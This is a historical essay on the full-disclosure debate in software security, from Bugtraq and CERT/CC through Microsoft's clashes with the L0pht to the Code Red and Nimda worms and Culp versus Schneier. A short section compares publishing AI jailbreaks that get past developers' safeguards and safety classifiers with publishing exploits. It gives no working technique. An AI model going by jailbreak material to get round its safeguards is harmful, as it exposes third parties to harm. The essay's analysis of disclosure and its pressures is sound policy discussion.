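# Full disclosure of software flaws, its effect on vendors, and whether published jailbreaks affect AI developers in the same way

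## What full disclosure is and where it came from

Full disclosure is the practice of publishing everything one knows about a security flaw in software, to everyone at once, whether or not the company that makes the software has a fix. Security researchers took it up in earnest in 1993 on Bugtraq, an open mailing list. Software companies hated it, and some threatened to sue. Over the next fifteen years, Microsoft and other companies set up teams to receive reports from outsiders, began releasing fixes on a schedule and agreed to deadlines. Supporters of full disclosure credit publication with much of that change. Since 2022, outsiders have also published ways to get AI models to give help their developers wanted them to refuse.

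### One flaw, from advisory to fix

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the system's owner did not allow. Discussion in Bugtraq's first recorded week centered on a vulnerability in xterm, a program that gave users of Unix computers a window for typing commands. Xterm could save a log of a session to a file, and on many machines it ran with the administrator's powers no matter who started it. CERT/CC warned in an advisory of November 11, 1993 that an ordinary user could therefore create or alter any file on the machine, and from there take full control of it. CERT/CC, the coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, has passed flaw reports to software companies, or vendors, since 1988.

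A patch is a change to software that removes a vulnerability. The X Consortium, which published the windowing system that xterm belonged to, had a patch ready that switched the logging off. Some customers ran a computer maker's own version of xterm instead, and CERT/CC could only tell them that it was "hopeful that patches will be forthcoming". A vulnerability is called a zero-day when it is public, or attackers are already using it, before the vendor has a patch, so the xterm flaw was a zero-day for those customers. NASA's incident response team, NASIRC, warned that the recommended fixes might cause new problems and admitted that it had no complete solution either.

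An exploit is code that uses a vulnerability. If it only shows that the vulnerability can be used, people call it a proof of concept. On November 16 a hacker named Peter Shipley posted an exploit for xterm to Bugtraq. Sixteen months later, Margarita Suarez (1995), in *safe logging xterm*, told the list that the windowing system's new release came with logging turned off. Suarez and colleagues at Columbia University had wanted to keep the feature, so they had rewritten xterm to run with administrator powers only when it needed them.

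### Reporting before Bugtraq

After the Internet Worm, a self-spreading program, struck in November 1988, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA asked Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute to set up CERT/CC, a center where experts could coordinate. William Scherlis, who helped found it, told Communications of the ACM that it was meant to give institutions a safe place to share what they might not want to make public.

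Richard Pethia, who managed CERT/CC, told a Senate subcommittee in 1996 that the center published nothing about a vulnerability until a repair or workaround existed, unless there was a major threat. He said early publication would help intruders more than administrators, because intruders were well connected and shared techniques quickly, while administrators were overworked and slow to install patches. Once a fix existed, CERT/CC sent out an advisory explaining the problem and the remedy, but not how to exploit the flaw.

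By then it had sent 119 advisories directly to more than 100,000 sites. Pethia also said that it received an average of 35 new vulnerability reports a quarter in 1995, or about 140 for the year. The list of advisories attached to the testimony has 18 for 1995. Duplicates and minor flaws may account for part of the gap, but someone who reported a flaw could easily have waited a long time to see any result.

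The bigger grievance was with vendors. The technology writer Simson Garfinkel (2005), in *Beyond Passport Vulnerabilities*, recalled that around 1990 people who found a flaw would tell the vendor and a few trusted professionals, and that many people considered wider disclosure irresponsible. Vendors often issued no patch and put the fix in their next release instead, and customers who did not know it was there saw no reason to upgrade. Vendors left many other flaws unfixed, since a secret flaw did them no harm. As the 1990s went on, more of the people finding flaws were students, consultants and reformed hackers from outside the trusted circle, and Garfinkel kept hearing from people who had written to a company and received no answer.

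Administrators had already tried limited disclosure. From 1989 to 1991, they traded details of flaws on Zardoz, a semi-private mailing list whose owner vetted each subscriber, but intruders tried to get its archives.

### Bugtraq and the lists that followed it

Scott Chasin started the Bugtraq mailing list on November 5, 1993. Anyone could join, and at first nobody screened the posts. *From subversives to CEOs*, Goerzen and Coleman's history of how hackers became security professionals, describes NASA and university staff arguing there with people from the hacker underground. The charter invited members to explain Unix security holes thoroughly, including how to exploit and fix them, but also said that the list was not about cracking systems. Those two statements are a little hard to reconcile, as critics of full disclosure have pointed out ever since.

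Most of the 34 messages in the first week's index of Bugtraq (1993) concern xterm or CERT/CC's advisories. Posters complained that the xterm advisory left out what administrators needed to know. Dave Hayes (1993), writing from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in *Xterm security hole*, asked whether logging really had to be removed altogether. People there used it, he wrote, and "I don't understand exactly what the problem is". Shipley's exploit showed what the problem was. Brian Bartholomew (1993), in *Re: CERT Advisory CA-93:17*, thanked Shipley for leaving out the "legal noise" and wished for posts that administrators could drop straight into an automated testing system. The next day Dave Goldberg, of the research organization MITRE, reported that he had tried and failed to reproduce the flaw on an older version. Shipley (1993) agreed that the vendor might have fixed it by accident.

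The list's openness caused problems within a year. In October 1994 someone posted what looked like credit card numbers. When one subscriber called for moderation, John Hawkinson, in *Re: Time for moderation?*, told the subscriber to start another list, since Bugtraq was about "free dissemination of information". Chasin (1994), in *FROM THE MODERATOR*, reminded the 2,000 members that posting passwords and card numbers broke the charter, and threatened to screen posts if the "noise" continued. It did, and in May 1995, when the list had 2,500 subscribers, Chasin (1995), in *From the moderator*, announced the removal of 43 of them in two days. On June 5 Chasin (1995), in *MESSAGE FROM MODERATOR*, imposed moderation, again blaming noise, and offered to lift it if traffic improved. Goerzen and Coleman add that moderation was later used to keep out stolen data and exploit code with hidden malicious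 functions.

Posting to the list then stopped for a while, until Elias Levy, who posted as Aleph One, took over in May 1996 with the message *BUGTRAQ IS BACK* (1996). In a statement reprinted in Brian Martin's *Full Disclosure* (2000), Levy asked people who found flaws to work with the vendor first and to stay quiet as long as it was making an honest effort. But once a patch was out, Levy wanted every detail published. Attackers could work out the flaw by studying the patch anyway, so secrecy at that stage kept the details only from defenders. Users also needed the details to check that the patch worked, and Levy had seen many patches that did not.

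By 1997, flaws in Microsoft's Windows NT took up so much of Bugtraq that Russ Cooper, a security consultant, started NTBugtraq just for them. Hackers were accusing Microsoft of stonewalling at the time. Bugtraq had passed 40,000 subscribers by 2000. In July 2002, Len Rose founded the Full-Disclosure list for people who thought Bugtraq had changed for the worse. That same month, the security company Symantec was buying SecurityFocus, which had owned Bugtraq since 1999. According to Virus Bulletin's *Bugs galore* (2002), the purchase worried some contributors enough that they set up another alternative, Bugdev.

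In March 2014, John Cartwright, who ran the Full-Disclosure mailing list, closed it after a researcher demanded large-scale deletions and threatened legal action. The programmer known as Fyodor restarted it within weeks. Symantec stopped approving posts to Bugtraq in February 2020. A new owner, Accenture, announced in January 2021 that it would shut the list down, reversed the decision two days later, and then left the list inactive. The researcher Jonathan Brossard relaunched Bugtraq at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2026 (Bugtraq, 2026).

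### Non-disclosure, coordinated disclosure and full disclosure

Somebody who finds a vulnerability can tell nobody, tell the vendor first, or tell everyone. Each policy has a serious argument behind it.

Under non-disclosure, the details stay private for good. ZDNet's *CERT to disclose software flaws* reported one argument for it, made at a conference in July 2000 by Marcus Ranum, a security specialist and longtime critic of publication: "Full disclosure is creating armies and armies of script kiddies", meaning unskilled attackers who run other people's tools. Pethia had made a similar observation four years earlier, that easy tools let even technically naive intruders look for victims. Any large program also contains far more flaws than anyone publishes, and most of them may never hurt anybody. The weakness of non-disclosure is that it assumes attackers will not find the same flaws themselves.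 Its success is also hard to measure because, as CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* points out, secret flaws leave little data behind.

Coordinated disclosure starts with a private report to the vendor. During the embargo that follows, those who know about the flaw keep quiet while the vendor works on a patch. The details are published when the patch is ready or on an agreed date. Vendors used to call this "responsible disclosure", a name that CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* rejects as too vague.

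Supporters of waiting argue that publishing a flaw before there is a patch exposes users who may have no way to protect themselves. Even Martin, who thought vendors often stalled, accepted some delay as legitimate, because a vendor has to test its patch on every affected version and on different hardware, and a hasty patch can leave a close variant of the flaw open. Coordinated disclosure is now the official norm. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written by the American cybersecurity agency CISA with the NSA and British, Dutch and Japanese agencies, recommends it to software suppliers generally. It also warns against long embargoes, because attackers may find the flaw in the meantime and because a secret that many people know tends to leak. CERT/CC had already set a 45-day limit on its own silence in October 2000.

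Under full disclosure, the person who finds a flaw publishes the details without waiting for the vendor to fix it. The finder may warn the vendor shortly beforehand or not at all, and usually publishes a proof of concept along with the description. Customers then know how bad the problem is, can act on it, and can take it into account the next time they buy software. Other researchers can check that the flaw is real.

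In practice the policies overlap. Levy ran the best-known full-disclosure list but preferred that finders go to the vendor first. A coordinated report can end in full disclosure if the deadline passes without a patch.

### Self-defense and pressure

People who defend publication usually claim both that it lets users protect themselves and that it forces vendors to act.

The xterm episode is decent evidence that disclosure helps users defend themselves, since administrators used the list to test their machines and to ask whether they could keep a feature they relied on. It is no evidence that disclosure puts pressure on vendors, because the X Consortium had its patch before Shipley posted anything. How well users can defend themselves also depends on who they are. Bugtraq's early readers were mostly Unix people, and some could edit the source code and rebuild a program themselves, which a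 shopkeeper running somebody else's online checkout software could not do. Garfinkel thought that exploits for products whose makers had gone out of business probably did more harm than good, and in those cases there was also no vendor left to pressure.

In *Debating Full Disclosure* (2007), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier made the best-known version of the argument that publishing flaws pressures vendors to fix them. He reasoned that a vulnerability mostly hurts customers, so the vendor has little reason to pay for a repair unless the flaw brings bad publicity. In his account, companies ignored private reports. When researchers announced a flaw but withheld the details, companies dismissed it as "theoretical", and some threatened legal action. Schneier wrote that companies fixed flaws only after researchers published the full details. He concluded that coordinated disclosure works only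 because vendors face the threat of full disclosure.

CERT/CC's own manager, Pethia, accepted part of this. He told the Senate in 1996 that vendors cared most about getting products out quickly, and that this was unlikely to change until customers demanded better security. Levy similarly said in an October 2000 interview, archived by the University of Fribourg, that vendors would take security seriously only when their customers did. The two camps agreed that customer demand would make vendors improve security, but disagreed about whether publishing exploits was a sensible way to create that demand, given what attackers would do with them in the meantime.

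Martin's essay describes a case in which publication may have pushed a vendor to release a patch sooner. In mid-1998 the security company RepSec found several flaws in Solaris, Sun Microsystems' version of Unix, and proposed to publish them in two weeks. Sun asked for at least a month, then for more time. After a little over two months, one of RepSec's customers lost patience and posted the details to Bugtraq, and Sun released a full patch within days. Martin, a former RepSec employee, took this as proof that full disclosure was the fastest remedy. That may be true, but Sun had been working on the problem for two months, so the patch may have been nearly finished when the details were posted. The dates alone don't show whether publication brought the release forward by months or by a few days.

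The claim that full disclosure puts pressure on vendors has always been hard to prove, because doing so requires knowing what a vendor would have done if the flaw had not been published. It is easier for an administrator to show that a published detail helped to protect a machine.

### From software flaws to jailbreaks

AI developers, the companies that build and deploy AI models, try to stop their models from helping people do harm. Their safeguards include training, filters, access limits, and monitoring. One kind of filter is a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests or answers it rates as dangerous. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give help that its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests.

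Publishing a jailbreak resembles posting an exploit, but the argument that disclosure helps people protect themselves mostly doesn't apply. The people at risk are often third parties, whom a stranger might harm with the model's help, and knowing the jailbreak's wording does not protect them. The case for publication therefore rests mostly on the pressure it puts on the developer. It is also less clear what counts as a patch. The web edition of CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) warns that the usual assumption, that the vendor is best placed to fix a flaw, may not suit some problems in AI. Its example is a weakness in every classifier trained by gradient descent, a standard training method, which no single company could repair. With a jailbreak of one company's model, it is at least clear whom to notify. It is still uncertain whether publication makes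 that company do anything a private report would not, and whether the company repairs more than the one published jailbreak.

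## Microsoft and its hacker critics, 1997 to 2000

The first sustained attempt to shame a vendor into better security began in 1997 and targeted Microsoft, which was selling Windows NT to businesses as a safer alternative to Unix. Over two years, a small group of programmers and hackers published a series of tools to show that it was not as safe as Microsoft claimed. In *Wearing Many Hats*, the full report behind their shorter history, Goerzen and Coleman draw on archives and dozens of interviews, and credit campaigns like this one with eventually changing the company. Adam Shostack, who spoke at one of the hacker conferences where the campaign played out, thought they had captured the period well (*Wearing Many Hats*, Shostack + Friends Blog). But many of the interviewees were hackers, who have an interest in being remembered as the ones who made Microsoft change, so it's worth checking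 what Microsoft did, and when, against documents from the time.

### Pwdump

Windows NT stored a hash of each user's password, a scrambled value computed from the password, and disguised the hashes as an extra precaution. On March 22, 1997, Jeremy Allison, a programmer at the software company Cygnus Solutions, released a program called pwdump, which showed that anyone with an administrator's powers could remove the disguise and list the hashes. In *Windows NT password hash retrieval*, Allison (1997) called it a "handy utility", and it did have a legitimate use, which was to copy users' passwords from NT to Unix machines. But Allison was also making a point about Microsoft's marketing. He told the trade paper EE Times that the company knew its password scheme was weaker than Unix's, "but I guess they'll really know it now".

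In *'Utility tool' can crack user passwords*, published in EE Times nine days after the release, Lange (1997) called the problem a major security flaw. Mike Nash, the marketing director for NT Server, agreed that someone could decrypt passwords this way but said they would first need administrative privileges. Goerzen and Coleman quote a firmer official statement, in which Microsoft said that "the reported problem is not a security flaw in WindowsNT" and that it only showed how important it was to protect administrator accounts.

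Microsoft had some outside support from the Dutch consultant Jos Visser, who thought the press had greatly exaggerated the danger. In *On NT Password Security* (1997), he argued that an intruder with an administrator's powers can already do almost anything on a machine, so stealing its passwords adds little, except that people tend to use the same password elsewhere. The US Department of Energy's incident response team, CIAC, disagreed. In its April 9 bulletin, *Windows NT SAM permission Vulnerability* (1997), it classed the problem as a vulnerability and partly blamed NT's default settings. Microsoft (1997) came close to conceding the point about defaults in a guide to securing NT, first issued on April 10 and revised in August. It described the default settings as "highly relaxed", on the theory that the average customer did not want to worry about a locked-down system, and said it was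 looking into safer ones.

By May 5, about six weeks after Allison's release, Microsoft had released a fix. It let an administrator encrypt the stored hashes with a key unique to each computer, after which pwdump no longer worked. According to Microsoft TechNet's *Where NT Stores Passwords*, the feature first came out as a separate hotfix and then more widely in Service Pack 3, a bundle of updates for NT. Visser warned that Microsoft had not fully tested the hotfix. An administrator also had to choose between leaving the key on the machine, where Visser expected somebody to find it before long, and supplying it by hand at every restart, which meant a server that crashed at night would stay down until someone came in.

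This is better evidence that publication works than the Solaris case, in which Sun was already working on a patch. Microsoft had publicly denied that there was anything to fix, then released an incompletely tested fix aimed at one published program. The company may have planned stronger encryption for Service Pack 3 anyway, but that would be quite a coincidence.

### L0phtCrack

The next tool came from the L0pht (pronounced "loft"), a group of hackers who shared a workshop in Boston. One member, Peiter Zatko, known as Mudge, worked at the research company BBN, which had begun to install Windows machines. He knew how to audit Unix but had no way to test the strength of Windows passwords. In *'Microsoft Was Freaking Out'*, an oral history of the group by Fisher (2018), Mudge recalled writing a program to do this in about a day. The L0pht released it in April 1997 as L0phtCrack. It took the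 password hashes produced by pwdump and showed how many of the passwords a computer could guess. A version with a graphical display soon made the results easy for anyone to see.

Mudge wanted Microsoft to publish its specifications before a product went on sale, so that "3,000 hackers and crypto experts" could look for flaws while there was still time to fix them (Lange, 1997, *Hackers keep the heat on Windows NT security*). Nash replied that more than 100,000 people had tested NT 4.0 before its release. That was a different kind of test, because someone trying out a new operating system at work will notice if it crashes but is unlikely to study how it stores passwords. Nash advised choosing strong passwords and guarding the administrator account. Philip Eskelin, a consultant who recommended NT networks to large companies, thought Microsoft was "blowing off" a serious problem and suggested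 that it start working with the hackers.

The L0pht also warned that the next version of its program would not need administrator access, and said it hoped to give Microsoft at least a week's notice. Nash called the claim unsubstantiated. In July the group answered his main objection by releasing version 1.5, which worked on logins captured as they crossed a network. It exposed a weakness in an older way of scrambling passwords, which NT still used to communicate with Windows 95 machines.

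When L0pht (1997) announced the new version on July 15, about three months after the warning, Microsoft already had a fix that stopped NT machines from sending passwords in the older form. In a long and very rude post to Bugtraq on July 24, titled "Windows NT rantings from the L0pht", Mudge explained why few customers could use it. The fix worked well on networks with only NT machines, but almost every business also had Windows 95 machines, which could no longer connect. Mudge added that the earlier fix had only got in the administrator's way. He had opened the post (L0pht, 1997) by complaining that Microsoft had given the finders no credit. If this was how the company treated people who pointed out problems, he wrote, it was "no wonder that people prefer to release things to the public".

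Microsoft responded to both tools within weeks or months, but both times it left the underlying design alone, in large part to preserve compatibility. A company cannot easily drop an old login method while millions of its customers' machines depend on it. In the trade paper ENT's September article *Backward Compatibility Keeps NT 5.0 Vulnerable*, Swoyer (1997) reported that hackers and analysts expected the same need for compatibility to weaken the new security features of NT 5.0, which Microsoft later sold as Windows 2000.

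### The dinner in Las Vegas

The first Black Hat Briefings, a conference meant to bring hackers and security professionals together, took place in Las Vegas on July 9 and 10, 1997. Microsoft sent people, which *Microsoft hops in bed with NT hackers* (Thurrott, 1997) described as an unheard-of reversal of policy. Paul Leach, Microsoft's director of NT architecture, twice interrupted a talk by the hacker Hobbit (Al Walker) to dispute a point about encryption.

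Between Black Hat and the DEF CON conference that followed, some Microsoft employees quietly had a meal with three of their loudest critics, Walker, Mudge and Yobie Benjamin, a consultant whom Lange had named as co-author of pwdump. Hackers later called it "The Dinner". Lange collected differing accounts of the meeting at the time, which Goerzen and Coleman retell. Carl Karanan, NT's marketing director, said Microsoft had "opened up a dialogue" and that hackers "do a service". Benjamin called the meeting a good first effort that would probably lead to more cooperation. Mudge, who had nearly walked out after seven minutes, said "They were so not getting it" and thought the Microsoft people had come because somebody made them.

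These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Benjamin was judging the fact that Microsoft came and Mudge was judging what it understood. No change at Microsoft can be traced to the dinner, and the L0pht's rant about missing credit came only two weeks later. Dominique Brezinski, a former Microsoft programmer who spoke at the same conference, also criticized the company that month for answering some bug reports slowly, according to Computerworld New Zealand's *Rough year looms for NT security, say hackers*. Brezinski and the other specialists interviewed did not think NT was fundamentally less secure than its rivals. It was newer, and many people had suddenly started examining it.

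In another session at Black Hat, a panel of hackers answered questions from security professionals. MITRE staff took notes, and their *Summary of the Black Hat Briefings (9-10 July 1997)* records that most of the panel thought a finder should contact the vendor first and allow time for a fix. For an especially dangerous flaw, they might publish a deliberately crippled exploit. But they agreed that most vendors saw no need to fix anything until exploit code was public.

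### Private reports to Microsoft

David LeBlanc had almost the opposite experience. In 1996 he worked for Internet Security Systems, a small company that made a tool for finding security holes, and more or less ran the first mailing list on NT security. Jim Kelly of Microsoft phoned him, said he had been reading his posts, and asked to hear about any flaws first. LeBlanc reported many over the next three years. In Microsoft's *Before We Had MSRC* (2009), LeBlanc, by then a Microsoft employee, recalled that the company fixed every one, some within a week or two, and that he "never had to use the threat of full disclosure".

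If that account is right, the hackers' panel was wrong about at least one vendor, and Microsoft was repairing privately reported flaws before pwdump became known. The case was not typical, though, because Kelly, who had sought LeBlanc out, turned out to be the architect of NT's security subsystem, so LeBlanc was writing directly to the person best placed to help. Other finders had to use the companies' ordinary channels. In The Washington Post's *A disaster foretold*, members of the L0pht said that when they reported bugs, company officials often asked, "Does anybody else know about this?" They were describing software makers generally, and both accounts are recollections from years later.

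Microsoft eventually made the L0pht an offer much like Kelly's. A member called Dildog (Christien Rioux) had published a flaw in Internet Explorer 4 and an exploit for it. Another member, Weld Pond, told Fisher that Microsoft "was freaking out" and then emailed the group a proposal. If the L0pht reported flaws to Microsoft before publishing them, the company would fix them and release a patch, and the group could then publish. The L0pht thought this was reasonable. Weld Pond remembered it as the first case of what people now call coordinated disclosure, though LeBlanc would presumably dispute that. Still, by publishing an exploit, the L0pht seems to have gained the kind of access that LeBlanc had got through a phone call.

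### A reporting address and numbered bulletins

Microsoft's formal system for handling flaws dates from 1998. The company created the second of its numbered security bulletins on June 26 of that year (Microsoft 1998), so the series probably began that month, about fifteen months after pwdump. In the third, on July 2, Microsoft offered a fix for a flaw that Paul Ashton had reported publicly on NTBugtraq. In August it named Georgi Guninski and NTBugtraq as its source for another flaw. A year earlier, the L0pht had complained of getting no credit.

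The Microsoft Security Response Center, or MSRC, receives reports of flaws in the company's products. Redmond Magazine's *MSRC* (2006) dates its founding to 1998. It may have had a slightly different name at first, since the bulletin that Microsoft emailed to customers on July 24, 1998 came from the "Microsoft Product Security Response Team", at secure@microsoft.com. The address may be older than the bulletin. Microsoft evidently had some official way to report flaws by July 1997, when Mudge sneered at its "proper" channels in a rant.

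In April 1999 Leach, the man who had interrupted Hobbit, wrote to Bugtraq because several posters had said that they did not know how to report a bug to Microsoft. Leach (1999), in *MS security bugs*, gave the address and copied out the automatic reply that they would receive. Fourteen months later, more and more people were posting that they had reported something and never heard back. The Microsoft Security Response Center replied in *Reporting Security Issues to Microsoft* (2000) that it had no record of most of these reports and suspected that they had gone to other addresses at the company.

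The campaign of 1997 came first and may have helped to produce the system of 1998, but NT's growth is another plausible cause. Sales of NT Server grew by 85 percent in 1996, according to figures Lange cited. More customers meant more people looking for flaws and more big companies with reason to insist on an answer. Karanan said in July 1997 that people were going after NT "because we have the volume", and predicted that Microsoft's response would improve. Microsoft might well have set up a response team without Mudge's help, though perhaps not as soon.

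### Back Orifice

Back Orifice, the most famous tool of the period, was released by the Cult of the Dead Cow, a hacker group that liked publicity. Microsoft dates the release to July 21, 1998, nearly four weeks after its second numbered security bulletin, so the tool cannot have prompted the company to start issuing bulletins. The program let someone remotely control a Windows 95 or 98 computer, see what its user typed and copy its files. Its name was a joke on BackOffice, Microsoft's server software.

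Microsoft took two weeks to respond to Back Orifice, using what was now its standard method, a security bulletin. The bulletin, its tenth of the year, was published on August 4 and denied that the program exposed any security flaw in Windows. Microsoft argued that a user had to install the program or be tricked into installing it, and that reputable companies already sold software that did much the same thing. The program did not run on Windows NT. Microsoft issued no patch, since by its account there was no flaw to fix, and advised users to avoid software from strangers.

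Microsoft was right that Back Orifice did not exploit a vulnerability. But it did show that once a user of Windows 95 or 98 had run a malicious program, very little stopped that program from reaching everything else on the machine. Microsoft partly admitted this in its bulletin. It explained that the two systems balanced security against ease of use and freedom of choice, that neither could resist every kind of attack, and that customers who needed more security should consider Windows NT.

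Dildog wrote the successor, Back Orifice 2000, for the Cult of the Dead Cow, which released it in 1999. It targeted NT because, as he told Fisher, "I figured I could make a bigger deal by hitting Windows NT". Microsoft could no longer recommend NT to worried customers as a system the tool did not affect. But like the original, the new program had to get onto a machine first, so it gave Microsoft no particular bug to fix. It was a vivid way to draw customers' attention to how Microsoft designed Windows, but a much weaker way to get a flaw fixed than pwdump, which Microsoft could disable with a single update.

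### Whether the tools armed attackers

Chris Goggans, a security engineer and Black Hat speaker, told Lange that Microsoft should spend less on the Rolling Stones song in its advertisements and more on security experts. But he also said "NT is not as safe as it had been, because of this hack". An angry employee could now use pwdump's code to get at other people's passwords. Benjamin himself said that anyone who wanted to attack an NT server now had everything they needed. The day after the first L0phtCrack came out, Mudge had messages from three other hackers who wanted to go further and get the passwords without administrator access.

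Goerzen and Coleman report that some opponents of full disclosure argued that it amounted to extortion, even if it did push vendors to act.

Mudge usually replied that attackers would find the flaws anyway. "If that information doesn't get out," he said in the Los Angeles Times' *A Surprising New Disguise for Computer Hackers*, "then only the bad guys will have it." Administrators could also run L0phtCrack to find out which of their users had chosen bad passwords, and so many wanted to that the program became a major source of income for the L0pht.

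The reply is a reasonable defense of publishing the flaw, but it doesn't really explain why the tool had to be so easy to use. The skilled attackers Mudge had in mind did not need a graphical display. Weld Pond admitted that a tool administrators could use was one that "anyone could use". Mudge said in Wired's *Beyond HOPE Hacks into Big Time* that an exploit with a simple interface and a good name "will get press", and "Microsoft hates that, and that's why we love it". So the same features that helped the tools embarrass Microsoft also made them usable by people who could never have written them. Nobody was counting break-ins, so the number that resulted is unknown.

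### What had changed by 2000

In March 1999 Microsoft publicly confirmed that a malicious program could use NT's screensaver to gain an administrator's powers, as Nextgov's *Microsoft confirms Windows NT security flaw* (1999) reported. Two years earlier, Microsoft had officially responded to pwdump with a denial. On January 18, 2000, at a large security conference in California, it relaunched its response center, which would operate seven days a week and respond to every report within 24 hours (Microsoft, 2000). Scott Culp, a product manager for security, said in an article Microsoft published with the announcement that the center was the one place in the company that "owns security as a global issue for all Microsoft products".

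This was an improvement for anyone without LeBlanc's connections. A stranger who found a flaw now had somewhere to send it, a promised reply and some prospect of public credit. Fixes for strangers' reports probably came faster too, though the evidence for that is weaker. Microsoft had fixed some of the bugs LeBlanc reported within a week or two as early as 1996, so it could already act quickly on reports from someone with connections.

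The design of the products is harder to assess. Windows 2000, which went on sale that February, had new security features, including a stronger way for users to log in. The broader claims about its security came from Microsoft as it prepared to sell the product. Culp said that the developers had asked "How does this affect security?" in every part of the system, and Microsoft called it the most secure operating system it had ever shipped.

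Christopher Budd joined the MSRC in April 2001. In BetaNews' *10 years after Bill Gates' Trustworthy Computing memo* (2012), he recalled that the center still belonged to the marketing group for Windows Server, because no other group at Microsoft had seen the value of fixing reported flaws. Other product groups resisted so often that the center's staff kept a list of their excuses. One was "It's just a theoretical issue". Schneier remembered companies also using the word "theoretical" to dismiss researchers. Budd and his colleagues sometimes found that they had more in common with the outsiders who reported flaws than with other Microsoft employees.

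## From the 2001 worms to Microsoft's security program

Microsoft's product groups were still resisting security fixes in the summer and fall of 2001, when two worms hit the company's customers. In February 2002, the company stopped work on Windows for about two months so that its developers could look for flaws. The worms exploited already published flaws, so it is hard to tell how much of the change was due to publication and how much to the worms.

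### A patch in June and a worm in July

eEye Digital Security, a California company that sold security products, found a flaw in IIS, Microsoft's software for running websites. An attacker could use it over the internet to take complete control of a server. eEye told Microsoft and waited. On June 18, 2001, Microsoft (2001) released a patch, warned that Windows 2000 Server was vulnerable as installed, and thanked eEye for working with it.

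eEye published its own advisory the same day. Maiffret (2001), in *All versions of Microsoft Internet Information Services, Remote buffer overflow*, explained the flaw in detail and promised a proof of concept within days, which would do no more than write a file to the server. The company had given Microsoft a more powerful exploit and said it would not release that one. It also pointed out that customers of one of its own products were already safe. Apart from the advertising, this was close to the policy Levy had recommended to Bugtraq's readers.

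Code Red, a worm that used the flaw, appeared on July 12. A mistake in its design kept it from spreading far, but on July 19 somebody released a corrected version. The worm defaced some of the websites it reached, and its author had programmed it to attack the White House's site. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and claffy counted more than 359,000 infected computers in less than 14 hours, with over 2,000 new infections a minute at the peak. They date Microsoft's patch to June 26, while Microsoft dates it to June 18. On either date, customers had more than three weeks to install it before the corrected version appeared.

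Most of them had not installed the patch, and news coverage did not quickly change that. Each day from July 24, Moore and colleagues checked a random 10,000 of the infected machines for the patch. By the end of the month only about 32 percent had it, although the press had widely reported that the worm would start spreading again on August 1. It did, infecting about 275,000 machines that day. The share with the patch rose to 64 percent only after that.

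Many owners probably did not know they had anything to patch. The number of infected machines rose sharply at about eight each morning and fell as offices closed, but companies don't switch off a real web server at night. Moore and colleagues suspected that these were ordinary office computers running the web server without their users' knowledge. They also found that Microsoft owned the networks with the most infected machines.

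Nimda followed on September 18. It spread by email, through infected websites and across shared folders, and CERT/CC (2001) found that it also looked for back doors that earlier worms had left on servers. Patches for the weaknesses it used had been available for months, according to experts cited in eWeek's *Latest Worm Nimda Spreads Via Many Paths*.

So many customers called Microsoft for help that the company bused engineers to its support center, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2014). Budd recalled in BetaNews that the two worms pushed the response center to the breaking point. The research firm Gartner advised companies hit by both worms to look for alternatives to IIS immediately. Its analyst John Pescatore conceded that rival products had security holes too, but said that patches for IIS came "almost weekly" (Redmond Channel Partner's *Gartner* (2001)). In eWeek's *Gartner Recommends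 Against Microsoft IIS*, he compared IIS to a Fiat, saying nobody should buy one without being ready to have it repaired often.

### Whether eEye was to blame

The research company Computer Economics put the cost of Code Red at more than $2 billion. Richard Smith, chief technology officer of the Privacy Foundation, thought that figure was "total hype", but argued that even a hundredth of it was too much to pay for the details eEye published. In his Bugtraq post *Can we afford full disclosure of security holes?*, Smith (2001) wrote that eEye could have announced the flaw, told people where to get the patch and given the technical explanation only to Microsoft.

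Marc Maiffret, who had posted eEye's advisory, replied furiously within about an hour. He wrote that Code Red was an almost identical copy of a worm from April that had used a different, unpublished flaw in IIS. Microsoft had patched that flaw without telling anyone, so the makers of intrusion detectors, which watch networks for signs of known attacks, had not known what to look for. He added that a programmer called hsj had published a better exploit than anything in eEye's advisory. Like Levy, he argued that attackers could work out a flaw from the patch.

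Maiffret had his company's reputation to protect, but the story of the April worm had some outside support. *Security Firm Blamed For Code Red Costs* (McWilliams, 2001) noted a Wall Street Journal report that the worm had infected an Energy Department laboratory, which called in the FBI. McWilliams also wrote that the worm had not spread widely. The episode shows that somebody could write such a worm without a published flaw, but the worm that did the great damage used a published one. The point about hsj helps eEye more than it helps full disclosure, since hsj had published an exploit too.

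### Culp's essay against "information anarchy"

In October Scott Culp, who now managed Microsoft's response center, made the company's case publicly in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001). He admitted that the worms could not have existed without flaws in the software, but argued that modern software is too complex ever to be free of flaws, so people have to be careful with the ones they find. By "information anarchy" he meant publishing step-by-step instructions for exploiting a flaw without regard for how others might use them.

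His evidence was that Code Red, Nimda and three other recent worms had all used flaws for which such instructions were widely available. The worms also used the published techniques, and some contained the same exploit code and even the same file names. Not all of the worms attacked Microsoft's products, and Linux and Solaris systems were also affected.

Culp then denied that the instructions had any of the benefits their publishers claimed. They did not help people protect themselves, he wrote, because "an administrator doesn't need to know how a vulnerability works" to install a patch, just as nobody needs to know how to cause a headache before taking an aspirin. They did not persuade people to act either, because vendors had released the patches as much as a year before the worms and few customers had installed them. He thought that publishing instructions to put pressure on vendors would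 undo the progress vendors had made in discussing flaws openly. If openness always led to attacks, he wrote, vendors would "have no choice but to find other ways to protect their customers".

Culp wanted researchers to report a flaw privately and work with the vendor until the patch was ready. They could then announce which products had the flaw, how serious it was and what to do about it. He thought this would at least keep novices from writing worms, though he did not expect it to end them. In November he announced a coalition of companies to promote the idea.

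Schneier replied that month in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (Schneier, 2001), which proposed a way to measure the harm from a single flaw. He asked readers to imagine a graph of the danger over time and called the area under the curve the window of exposure. The danger is low while nobody knows about the flaw and grows as more people learn of it. It jumps when someone writes a tool that lets unskilled people exploit the flaw, then drops after the vendor releases a patch, though never to zero because many machines go unpatched. Advocates of secrecy try to keep the danger low by limiting who knows about the flaw, while advocates of disclosure try to get it patched sooner.

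Schneier thought the years of unfixed flaws before Bugtraq had shown that publishing flaws worked better than keeping them secret. He pointed out that Culp had not promised quick fixes for the flaws people reported to him. Culp had compared publication to shouting "fire" in a crowded theater, and Schneier answered that there really was a fire.

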